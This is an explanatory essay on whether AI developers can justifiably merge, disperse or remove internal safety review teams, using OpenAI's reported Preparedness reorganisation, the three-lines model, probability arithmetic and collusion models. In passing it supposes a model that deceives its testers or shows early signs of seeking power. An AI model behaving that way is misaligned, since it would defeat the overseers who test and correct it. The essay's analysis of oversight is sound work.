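# When AI Developers Can Remove or Merge Independent Safety Review

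## What an independent safety review function is

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, but OpenAI denied the report.

The two accounts partly agree. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that separate senior people now answer for biological risk and for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that these people all report to its head of safety, a response also included in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Whether a safety check has been lost depends on what the check consisted of, and the word "disbanded" is too vague to tell us.

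Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, test their models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. They add safeguards when the results are worrying. The people who build a model often also test it during training. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that these researchers and engineers have strong incentives to release quickly and may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Several developers have therefore given some employees the job of checking their colleagues' work. A company that creates such a job can also abolish it, move it or let it weaken, and the question is when such a change is defensible.

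### Review, research and policy

A review function is a group of people whose job is to check the safety of work done by others in the same company and to report what they find. A clear example is a separate team that tests a finished model again before release, using prompts the development team has never seen. An engineer who tests her own safeguard is doing something useful, but it isn't review because the work is her own. A colleague who notices a flaw and mentions it only to the person who made it isn't reviewing either, because nobody with authority over the release hears about it.

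Safety review differs from safety research and policy work. Safety researchers invent methods, such as a training technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably or a new way to catch a model that deceives its testers. Reviewers apply existing methods to one model or one decision. Policy teams write rules, such as what customers may use a model for. OpenAI (2025) described all three kinds of work in an account of its voluntary commitments: teams that research trustworthy systems, "platform safety" teams that write and enforce the usage policies, and a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

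Few real teams do only research or only review. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, made the Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluation, monitoring and forecasting, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up a team with an explicit mandate to demonstrate how the company's own alignment methods (its techniques for making models behave as intended) could fail. Its members run experiments, as researchers do, but they test other people's work, so most of what they do counts as review.

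The label "safety" does not reliably show how much checking a developer does. Schuett (2022) observed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility, and he advised companies against simply assigning it to them. If a developer doubled its safety research staff and halved the number of people who check releases, its total safety headcount might well rise.

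### The three lines

Banks and many other companies divide this work using a scheme called the three lines. It developed around the turn of the century and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued the current version in 2020, and in a 2022 article Schuett worked out who would fill each line at an AI company.

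The first line builds the product and is responsible for its risk. For a new language model, this is the research lead, who might decide to train it further on carefully chosen data, or to offer it only through the company's own servers so that nobody can copy it.

The second line sets limits and challenges the first. For example, a risk team might set how capable a model can become at cyberattacks before extra safeguards are required, and ask the research lead why the tests stopped where they did. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

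The third line, internal audit, checks both of the others and reports to the board of directors. Schuett's audit article supplies a good AI example. Developers have published frameworks in which they commit to pause work if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have every incentive to conclude that the safeguards are strong enough. Internal auditors would sit in on the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether the company had kept to its framework or merely ticked the boxes. Schuett puts the division of labour neatly: the chief risk officer reports to the board on the current level of risk, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report. (People also use "internal audit" for any test that a company runs in-house. Such a test belongs to the third line only if the testers answer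 to the board.)

In its 2020 three-lines model, the IIA explicitly treats the lines as roles, not as boxes on an organisation chart. It allows a company to combine first-line and second-line roles, even in one person. It also holds that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. The IIA is stricter about internal audit. If the head of audit takes over some risk management, the IIA no longer regards audit as independent in that area, and a board that wants independent assurance there has to get it from a qualified third party. A developer can therefore merge its risk team into its research division without breaking the three-lines model, but it would break the model if it merged its internal auditors into that division.

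In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% reported that their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he did find concerns only internal audit, and some of it is thin. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics complain that second-line staff sit too close to the people who earn the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. Another concern is that, with several layers of checkers, each may assume that another has done the job. Schuett takes these as reasons to implement the model well, but they are at least as good a reason not to treat the existence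 of three lines as proof that any checking has been done. The model is useful here mainly because it provides terms for asking who checks whom.

Based on public information, frontier AI developers did not appear to have an internal audit function as of 2024. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet did have one, though Schuett's impression was that such teams often neglect AI's risks to society. So when an AI developer reorganises "safety review", it is nearly always moving second-line staff, who were only partly independent before the move.

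### Five parts of independence

Partial independence is easier to discuss as five parts than as a single quantity, because a company can remove any one of them and leave the other four in place.

The reporting line is the chain of managers who control a reviewer's pay, budget and career. For internal audit, the IIA wants that line to run primarily to the board, although the head of audit may also report to a senior manager on administrative matters. Second-line leaders, such as a chief risk officer, may also have a direct line to the board, and the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions.

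A review function's budget usually follows its reporting line, but the two need separate treatment because a reviewer can answer to the board and still lack the staff, time or computing power to test a model properly. Computing power is a serious constraint in AI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Monitoring is not review, but large tests on a frontier model draw on the same scarce supply, so whoever allocates the machines can limit the tests without changing the reviewers' mandate.

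Independent reviewers also need access to information. The IIA calls for auditors to have "unfettered access" to the people, resources and data they need. OpenAI called its board's Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee, and said in the same announcement that company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee may have other sources, but to the extent that it relies on briefings, its members depend on the managers they oversee to tell them what went wrong. This is a particular risk for outside directors because they work part-time.

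The power to stop work is the authority to hold a training run or a release until a named higher body overrules the hold. Few reviewers have it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approval to further evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI said when it revised the framework that the company's leaders make the final decisions. A release therefore goes ahead when leadership approves it, whatever the group advised. If the group had the power to stop work, it could hold the release until someone overruled the hold under their own name.

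Internal auditors, by design, lack the power to stop a release. The IIA protects their independence by keeping them out of management decisions, and holding back a release is clearly a management decision. No single body can therefore have both the fullest independence in the auditors' sense and the power to stop a release. A developer that wants both needs two bodies, or must accept that the one that can stop a release belongs to management.

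Finally, safety reviewers need protection from dismissal. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. To protect auditors, the IIA calls for the board to hire and fire the head of audit. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, by contrast, the chief executive appointed members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. A fixed term may offer some protection while it lasts, but a chief executive who wants to remove a member can wait until it ends.

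Even a reviewer who has all five on paper may not fully have them in practice. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and Schuett describes staying independent as a continuing struggle for every audit function.

### What can happen to a review function

Six kinds of change recur, and news reports tend to run them together.

| Change | What the company does | Who checks afterwards |
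|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ends the review function without giving its duties to anyone else | Nobody |
| Merger | Places reviewers and the people they review under one manager below the chief executive | The same reviewers, with a new common boss |
| Dispersal | Splits the review team and moves its members into the teams that build the product | Former members of the team, each alongside the people they check |
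| Outsourcing | Ends the duty inside the company and gives it to an outside assessor, an organisation outside the developer that examines its models or safety controls | The outside assessor |
| Automation | Gives the checking to software in place of people | The software, and whoever reads its output |
| Unannounced decline | Leaves posts vacant, cuts review time or ignores findings, with no formal change | The same team, on paper |

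The words "below the chief executive" are needed because everyone in a company shares a chief executive, so every review function would otherwise count as merged. Dispersal usually involves a merger, since a reviewer who joins a product team normally gets that team's manager. But reviewers can be dispersed without a merger if they work with the engineers every day while a head of safety outside the team sets their pay and reads their reports.

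A developer outsources safety review only if its internal duty to do that review ends. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get access to training data, source code and discussions with the engineers, as each assessment required. These assessments are an additional check, and they would become outsourcing only if OpenAI closed an internal check because it had them. Goodfire's work is closer to expert help than to review in the sense used here, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

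An unannounced decline in safety review is the hardest change to see from outside. In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete learned from an OpenAI spokesperson that the company's Safety Advisory Group had been under a new leader for two months. A new leader doesn't indicate decline, but if outsiders can miss that change, they can also miss a vacant post. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. The Financial Times had reported the week before that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated framework in reply. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI had greatly reduced its safety review in a way that would not show on an organisation chart.

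### Names and duties

Management can easily keep or drop a team's name, but the team's duties and the five parts of its independence depend on particular people and powers. A team can therefore keep its name after losing its duties or independence, or still have both after management drops the name.

A safety review team can lose its independence while its name, members, tests and public web page stay the same, for instance when its head starts reporting to the executive responsible for the release date. A post can similarly remain in a company's documents after its holder leaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Engadget understood in August 2026 that the holder of that post had left it, and that the team was otherwise unchanged. Unless a company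 fills such a post again, nobody can use the right to propose changes that comes with it.

In the opposite case, a team disappears from the organization chart but its work continues. If the person who assessed biological risk still does so, with the same access and a manager who has no stake in the launch, little is lost except the team's name. But somebody still has to compare risks across subjects and notice, for example, when a model's biological and cyberattack risks are each tolerable but too high together. This duty is easy to lose when a company reassigns a team's subjects one by one, because no one obviously inherits it, and the gap won't show up in a list of who owns each subject. The Next Web remarked that after the reported split at OpenAI, no single team held the whole picture. On OpenAI's account, the head of safety would be responsible for this comparison.

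Finding out what a reorganisation has changed requires checking, for each duty, who performed it before, who performs it now, and which of the five parts of independence that person still has. Public documents give only a provisional answer for OpenAI because, according to Constantin, by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework that sets out most of these duties.

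## What a separate reviewer adds and what it costs

A reviewer makes a release safer only by catching defects that the engineers have missed. How many of those she catches depends on her skill and on whether she tends to overlook the same things they do. Companies keep reviewers separate in the hope that they will overlook different things from the engineers, but a separate reviewer usually knows less about the model and takes longer to check it. Simple probability shows how these effects trade off. The worked examples use illustrative numbers that make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real developer.

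### The chance that a defect passes two checks

Suppose a new model has a serious defect, such as a safeguard that stops working when the user writes in Welsh. The engineers miss it with probability p₁, and a reviewer who checks the model after them misses it with probability p₂. If the two misses are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more or less likely, the chance of both is p₁p₂. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, the engineers alone would let through one defect in ten, and the two checks together one in fifty (0.02). The reviewer stops four fifths of the defects the engineers miss, even though she is twice as likely as they are to miss one.

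Real misses are seldom independent, because a defect that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the next person too. To allow for this, let X₁ equal 1 when the engineers miss the defect and 0 when they catch it, and define X₂ in the same way for the reviewer. Both miss exactly when X₁X₂ = 1, so the chance of that is the average of X₁X₂, which equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of X₁ and X₂. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives

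chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With the numbers above, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.06, so the chance that a defect passes both checks rises from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.10 without a reviewer. She still misses only 20% of all defects, but she now misses 80% of those the engineers missed. At a correlation of about 0.67, she would miss all of them, and the chance of a defect getting through would be the same as without a reviewer.

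Now suppose the company merges her into the engineering team. She learns how the model was trained and where earlier versions went wrong, so her miss rate drops to 0.05. She also picks up some of the team's assumptions, so her misses correlate with theirs at 0.3. The formula then gives 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 0.025, which is almost as good as the result with the fully independent reviewer.

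| Illustrative case | Reviewer's miss rate | Correlation | Chance that a defect passes both checks | Share of the engineers' misses that she also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | – | 0.10 | 100% |
| Separate, independent | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Separate, correlated | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Embedded expert | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 25% |

A small change in the assumptions reverses the comparison. If the separate reviewer's correlation is 0.04 instead of zero, the embedded expert does as well as she does, and at 0.1 the merger is clearly better. A correlation of exactly zero is unlikely for people who studied the same subjects and read the same test reports.

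But the miss rate also has to include defects that the reviewer finds but doesn't report. If her new manager persuades her to drop a finding, the defect reaches the public just as if she had never seen it. If the embedded expert spots 95% of defects and her manager talks her out of reporting a fifth of those, her effective miss rate is 24%, which is worse than the outsider's 20% even before accounting for correlation. Embedding probably does make reviewers more expert, but the miss rate also depends on how many of their findings they report.

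### When separation is worth its cost

A separate reviewer is worth having when the expected loss she prevents exceeds the cost of her team, including the cost of delay. Suppose a developer makes 20 releases a year and 5% have a serious defect when the engineers start checking, an average of one defective release a year. The engineers alone would let one through every ten years on average, and adding an independent reviewer would reduce that to one every fifty years. She would prevent 0.08 escaped defects a year, so she is worth having if an escaped defect does more than 12.5 times as much damage as her team costs annually. If her misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the engineers' misses, she prevents only 0.02 a year, and the damage has to be more than 50 times the annual cost.

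Delay can easily be the largest part of that cost. Suppose the separate team costs $10 million a year and holds each release for three days, and each day of waiting costs the company $1 million. Over 20 releases a year, the delay costs $60 million. Review then breaks even when an escaped defect does $875 million of damage. Without the delay, it would break even at $125 million. A company that finds independent review too expensive may therefore need to shorten the wait for review, which is a much smaller change than restructuring the organisation.

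The more realistic alternative to a separate team is an embedded one. If the embedded team has the same $10 million budget and holds each release for only half a day, separation costs an extra $50 million a year and prevents about 0.005 more escapes a year than embedding does. An escape would have to do roughly $11 billion of damage to justify that expense. An embarrassing answer or a day's outage would do far less damage, but helping someone release a dangerous pathogen might well do that much. The same rule can therefore favour a merger for most of what a developer ships and separation for a few releases.

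If most of the harm from a defect would fall on people outside the company, the company's own loss is smaller than the total. A developer that counts only its own losses could assess them honestly and still merge a review team that the public would prefer it to keep.

### Why people who work apart make the same mistakes

All of this depends heavily on r, which is not necessarily low when people work separately. Software engineers once assumed it would be. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and where they disagree, the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs together can be more reliable than one good one.

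Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a separate program in which they had great confidence.

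Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and eight failed together on two tests.

One pair of versions shows how little even a highly reliable checker can add. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, written in California, passed 99.9% of the million tests but failed all 323 of those, so it could not have supplied the right answer in any case where version 8 was wrong. The correlation between their failures works out to about 0.59.

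Knight and Leveson traced the shared faults to hard parts of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain them. Inexperience doesn't fully explain them either, because the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

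The experiment has limits, most of which its designers pointed out. The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and the result may not carry over to other applications. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson defended a modest claim, that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but by less than the independence assumption predicts. The question is relevant again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes.

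Separating safety reviewers from developers is not enough to make the correlation between their errors small. If two teams judge biological risk by whether a model can answer chemistry questions, both will miss the risk from a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work, even if the teams have never met.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes two supposedly separate checks or components fail together. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, a researcher on design and human error, gives the example of the DC-10, an airliner with several hydraulic lines in case one broke. An accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that all the lines ran through, so more lines along the same route would not have helped. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states more generally that no amount of redundancy can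 bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the common cause.

A shared manager can be a common cause of this kind. Suppose that for 3% of serious defects, a manager anxious about the launch date overrules both the engineers and the reviewer. Then at least 3% of serious defects get through, however many more reviewers the company hires under that manager. For hardware, Jones recommends components from different makers that use different technologies, with no shared control, power or location. For reviewers, the equivalents would be different test methods, their own access to the model and a different boss. A reorganisation can take away any of these. A decision to save money by having everyone use the same test suite also takes away the different test methods, but newspapers would not report it as the end of a safety team.

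### How extra checks can lower safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a redundant check can be not just useless but harmful. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) was about security at American nuclear sites, where many people wanted more guards after the attacks of September 2001.

Sagan begins with components that can destroy each other. An extra aircraft engine keeps the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire. In his example, 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine. On that assumption, and if failures are rare, two engines are a little safer than one, but three are more dangerous than one. The nearest equivalent in safety review is the risk from access, because each person who tests a model without its safeguards could leak it or lose a password.

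His second argument applies more directly to review. Unlike spare parts in a machine, people know about each other, and they may relax because they believe somebody else will catch the problem. Sagan calls this social shirking. Engineers who know that a review team will test the model tomorrow may test it less thoroughly today, while the reviewers may assume that the engineers have already dealt with anything obvious. Norman suspected that something like this happened to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004 after reviews involving more than 100 people, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Because he only suspected it, the crash illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

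Under the formula, if only the engineers become less careful, their miss rate has to rise from 10% to 50% to cancel the benefit of an independent reviewer who misses 20% of defects. But if both become less careful and their miss rates double, to 20% and 40%, a correlation of just over 0.1 between their misses is enough to make the two checks together worse than the original engineers alone. At a correlation of 0.3, about 14% of defects get through, compared with 10% before the reviewer was added.

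People may also use up a safety margin by taking bigger risks. Sagan reads the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, one a backup for the other. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a postponement because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold then affected both seals. Other scholars blame pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had come to accept known faults, so the case doesn't prove Sagan right. The AI equivalent would be a company that starts training riskier models because it trusts its reviewers to stop the bad ones. If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the engineers', a 25% rise in defective releases cancels the reviewers' entire contribution.

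The practical strength of these effects is unknown. Replying to Sagan in the same journal, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, described the article as a warning that did not show extra guards to be useless. He wrote that there were no public data on the strength of any of the effects and that Sagan's conclusion depended on how he had modelled them. Sagan had assumed that each additional guard reduces every other guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which makes a force of six worthless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then never collapses, and with a 5% reduction it becomes almost perfectly effective and stays so. He also noted that guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while those with enough colleagues may be brave enough to stay. A lone safety reviewer who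 has to tell a chief executive to cancel a launch is presumably in a similar position.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common-cause failure, modeled as guards who secretly work for the attackers, made the system less safe as it grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show which of them would be enough to produce his result, but not whether real guards behave that way. Its results agree with the arithmetic above, in which shirking does the most damage when the checks are also correlated.

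Sagan's argument is a reason to be careful about how a company adds reviewers, but a much weaker reason to remove them, because people who became less vigilant when the reviewers arrived may not become more vigilant after the reviewers leave.

### The case for integration

The best argument for a merger starts with the team's knowledge of the model. Engineers who have spent six months on it know which training data caused trouble and which test results looked odd, while an outsider sees a summary. Someone who sits with the team can also object before a design is fixed, when a change takes an afternoon. The same change might take a month if the objection came a week before launch. The formula partly accounts for these benefits through a lower miss rate, but it omits the defects prevented by early questions.

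Integration also keeps responsibility with the people who create the risk. The Robens Report, a 1972 British inquiry into workplace safety, held that these people and those who work alongside them bear the main responsibility for reducing it. A separate safety department can weaken their sense of responsibility by giving them an excuse to treat safety as that department's job. This is the shirking Sagan describes, and it again suggests that a structure that lowers the engineers' own miss rate can be worth more than a second check.

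Safety work also tends to pile up. Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. It grows through duplication, rules written for one hazard but applied to all, and needlessly detailed requirements. Adding a safety activity is easy, especially after an accident, but anyone who proposes removing one has to explain why they want less safety. Clutter takes time and makes people cynical, since those who fill in pointless forms learn to fill in all forms without thinking. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who work around a safety measure, because they want to get the job done.

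Evidence of clutter comes from several industries. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of North American construction, where serious injuries and deaths have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. The researchers concluded that a significant reason was that safety activity had grown without a matching gain in protection. Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023), in *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, asked British and Australian healthcare staff which safety practices they could do without, and paperwork and duplication were among the most frequent answers. Staff opinion is weak evidence here, because a check that prevents a rare disaster will feel pointless nearly every time someone does it. Safety activities can also create unjustified confidence. Rae and Alexander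 (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, found this problem in both past accidents and everyday safety work. A review that always ends in approval may be worse than no review if executives treat the approval as evidence of safety.

This is a serious objection to any rule that forbids developers from ever closing a review function. Under such a rule, every committee set up after a scare would be permanent, and the useful ones would compete with the rest for engineers' attention.

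The most direct evidence against separate review comes from software delivery. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, studies how companies release and maintain software. Its *State of DevOps 2019*, by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, drew on six years of research and data from more than 31,000 professionals. The report compared lightweight approval, in which a colleague on the same team checks a change, with formal approval by a senior manager or an outside board. Respondents whose organisations used formal approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It was associated with slower processes and with larger, less frequent releases, in which more can go wrong. *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book from the same programme, went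 further and called outside approval worse than having no approval process at all.

DORA's explanation is essentially the argument from knowledge. Its guidance *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do.

The finding is worth taking seriously, but it comes from a survey, so it is hard to tell whether approval boards worsen performance or organisations add them because performance was already bad. DORA notes that organisations often respond to problematic releases by adding approvals. If so, organisations with a history of failure would have more boards even if every board did some good.

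Evidence from British financial companies is more mixed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, reviewed the technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. The firms' approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes, and some boards had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The boards that rejected nothing may have been rubber-stamping, but a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes went wrong, so a board with perfect judgement would still have approved about 96% of them. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes, as Regulation Tomorrow notes, which suggests that formal oversight does more than slow things down. This is also a correlation, and those firms may differ from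 the others in many other ways.

### Rare and irreversible harm

DORA's surveys concern changes that companies make often and can usually undo. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary by the software engineer Martin Fowler, the best teams release many times a day, fewer than 15% of their changes fail, and they recover within minutes. Under the break-even rule, outside approval of such changes would not be worthwhile even if it worked, because the loss from each failure is small and approval would delay every release.

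Many of an AI developer's changes are easy to reverse. If an adjustment to a chatbot's tone annoys people, the company can undo it the same afternoon, so a separate review committee for such changes would be unnecessary. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it on their own machines, can't be undone because nobody can recall the copies. Serving the model only from the company's own computers is safer because the company can switch it off, but that doesn't undo whatever someone has already done with it. The need for separate review therefore depends on whether the harm can be reversed, which withdrawing the product doesn't guarantee.

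When failures are frequent, a team also learns quickly whether its checks work. A software company that drops its approval board will know within weeks if more changes are failing. When harm is rare, the feedback may come far too late. The developer with 20 releases a year has about a 61% chance of getting through the next five years without a serious defect reaching the public if it removes its independent reviewer, and about a 90% chance if it keeps her. Five clean years are therefore only about one and a half times as likely with her as without her, so a manager who says "we merged the teams and nothing went wrong" has offered hardly any evidence that the merger was safe.

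The same difficulty affects claims of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that when failures have to be extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A developer can't count disasters to find out whether its two teams miss different problems.

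A developer could hide known flaws in test models, have the engineers and the reviewers examine the models separately, and use the results to estimate each team's miss rate and how correlated their misses are. Bunn suggested something similar for nuclear guards, who already face mock attacks. He wanted people outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Planting flaws would be much better than guessing, but it would reveal little about the defects that nobody has thought of planting, which are probably the ones both teams would miss.

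Independence also matters more relative to expertise as the checks become more reliable, and checks for catastrophic defects need to be very reliable. In the earlier example, where the checks were fairly poor, an embedded reviewer's better knowledge almost made up for her higher correlation with the other check. Suppose instead that each check misses one catastrophic defect in a thousand. If they are independent, one in a million gets past both. With a correlation of only 0.1, about one in ten thousand does, which is a hundred times worse. From there, halving the reviewer's miss rate reduces the chance that a defect gets past both by about 30%, while halving the correlation reduces it by about 50%.

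DORA's advice is compatible with this. DORA accepts that nobody should have sole control over a change from start to finish, calls it a mistake to treat all changes equally, and recommends identifying high-risk changes early so they get extra scrutiny. It would also keep the approval board for decisions that weigh time to market against risk to the business. Deciding whether to release a model with a new and dangerous ability is a clear example.

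A developer could therefore let engineers check each other's routine changes and send a separate reviewer only the releases that could cause irreversible harm. With three such releases a year instead of 20, the three-day wait in the earlier example would cost $9 million a year instead of $60 million. But someone has to decide which releases could cause such harm, and if the engineers decide alone, a release with a defect they overlooked may never reach the reviewer. The reviewer therefore needs the right to review a release that the engineers have classified as routine.

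A reviewer can work beside the engineers and learn most of what an embedded reviewer would. She is still separate as long as she chooses some of her own tests and reports to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

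## Reporting lines, careers and the power to stop work

Suppose a developer merges its reviewers into the group preparing a new model for release. The manager responsible for the launch date now also sets the reviewers' pay. Even if he is honest and never asks anyone to hide anything, his position affects what the reviewers find, write down and tell the people above him.

A manager's influence on a safety review begins with the choice of tests. A reviewer might have thirty tests on her list and time for only ten. Checking that the model refuses crude requests for bomb-making instructions takes a day, and the model will probably pass. Checking whether it can help a trained biologist past a problem in the laboratory takes two weeks, and a bad result would delay the launch. Her manager asks whether the two-week test is necessary. The question is fair because she can't run every test, but he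 would have had less reason to ask it about a test that couldn't delay the launch.

Suppose she runs the long test anyway, and the model gives useful help in three attempts out of twenty. She could write that the model can sometimes help with this, or that it can't do so reliably. Both are accurate, but her manager reads the draft first and suggests the second wording.

She then has to decide whether to take the matter further. With a shared manager, that means going over her own boss's head, which most people are reluctant to do. If she worked for a separate head of review, she would only have to hand in her report.

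These effects multiply. If she has an 80% chance each of running the right test, describing the result plainly and escalating it, a warning reaches the executives only about 51% of the time. Her miss rate in the earlier formula is then about 49%, although nobody has lied.

### Favours between a reviewer and a manager

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied why supervisors keep quiet, using a model in which an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the supervisor and worker can make a private deal, the supervisor may make much less effort and the owner may receive much less information.

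An example with invented figures shows when a manager and a safety reviewer would both gain from hiding a problem. The manager earns a $100,000 bonus if the launch is on time. If the reviewer hides her finding, there is a 10% chance that someone discovers it later and she loses $200,000 in earnings, which is a loss of $20,000 on average. A manager who controls her career can offer her a promotion worth $30,000, which leaves her $10,000 ahead if she keeps quiet. An engineer outside her reporting line can offer only a recommendation and some help, worth perhaps $5,000, so she would refuse and report the problem.

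The company, not the manager, pays for the promotion. A merger is therefore worse than the situation Tirole described, in which the worker has to compensate the supervisor out of his own gains.

The company could pay reviewers for findings that turn out to be correct. In the example, any reward above $10,000 would be enough. But if the manager were willing to offer her favours worth as much as his whole bonus, the reward would have to exceed $80,000 and rise whenever his bonus did. Giving her a different manager would probably cost less. Rewards also tempt reviewers to exaggerate. Tirole rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge evidence, but a reviewer who has to interpret three successes out of twenty could easily overstate what they show.

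A reviewer who reports to a different manager can still agree to skip a test. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover a supervisor who agrees not to look, as opposed to one who looks and then misreports. A test that nobody ran leaves no result to discover. If the chance of discovery falls from 10% to 2%, skipping the test costs the reviewer only $4,000 on average, and the engineer's $5,000 favour is now enough. A separate reporting line therefore needs a written test plan, agreed in advance with someone who has no stake in the launch, so that others can see if a test was skipped.

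Bac and Kucuksenel found that the owner can ignore deals of this kind when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. The finding fits an automated test that runs overnight, but not the two-week biology test, which is expensive, often inconclusive and easy to postpone.

A reviewer may also want favours from a future boss. Suppose she hopes to move into an engineering job that would be worth $150,000 more to her over her career, and annoying its manager would cut her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. Keeping quiet is again worth $30,000 to her, even if she reports to someone else. A developer can reduce this pressure by giving reviewers a route to senior posts within review, or by making them wait before they join a team whose model they have checked. Both measures have drawbacks, because former engineers make knowledgeable reviewers and good people may refuse a job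 that is hard to leave.

Most reviewers also care about what the model might do. If burying the finding would trouble the reviewer as much as losing another $15,000, she would report it despite the promotion. A developer with a shared manager can therefore still get honest reviews, but it depends more on hiring people with strong consciences.

### Safety work that is hard to count

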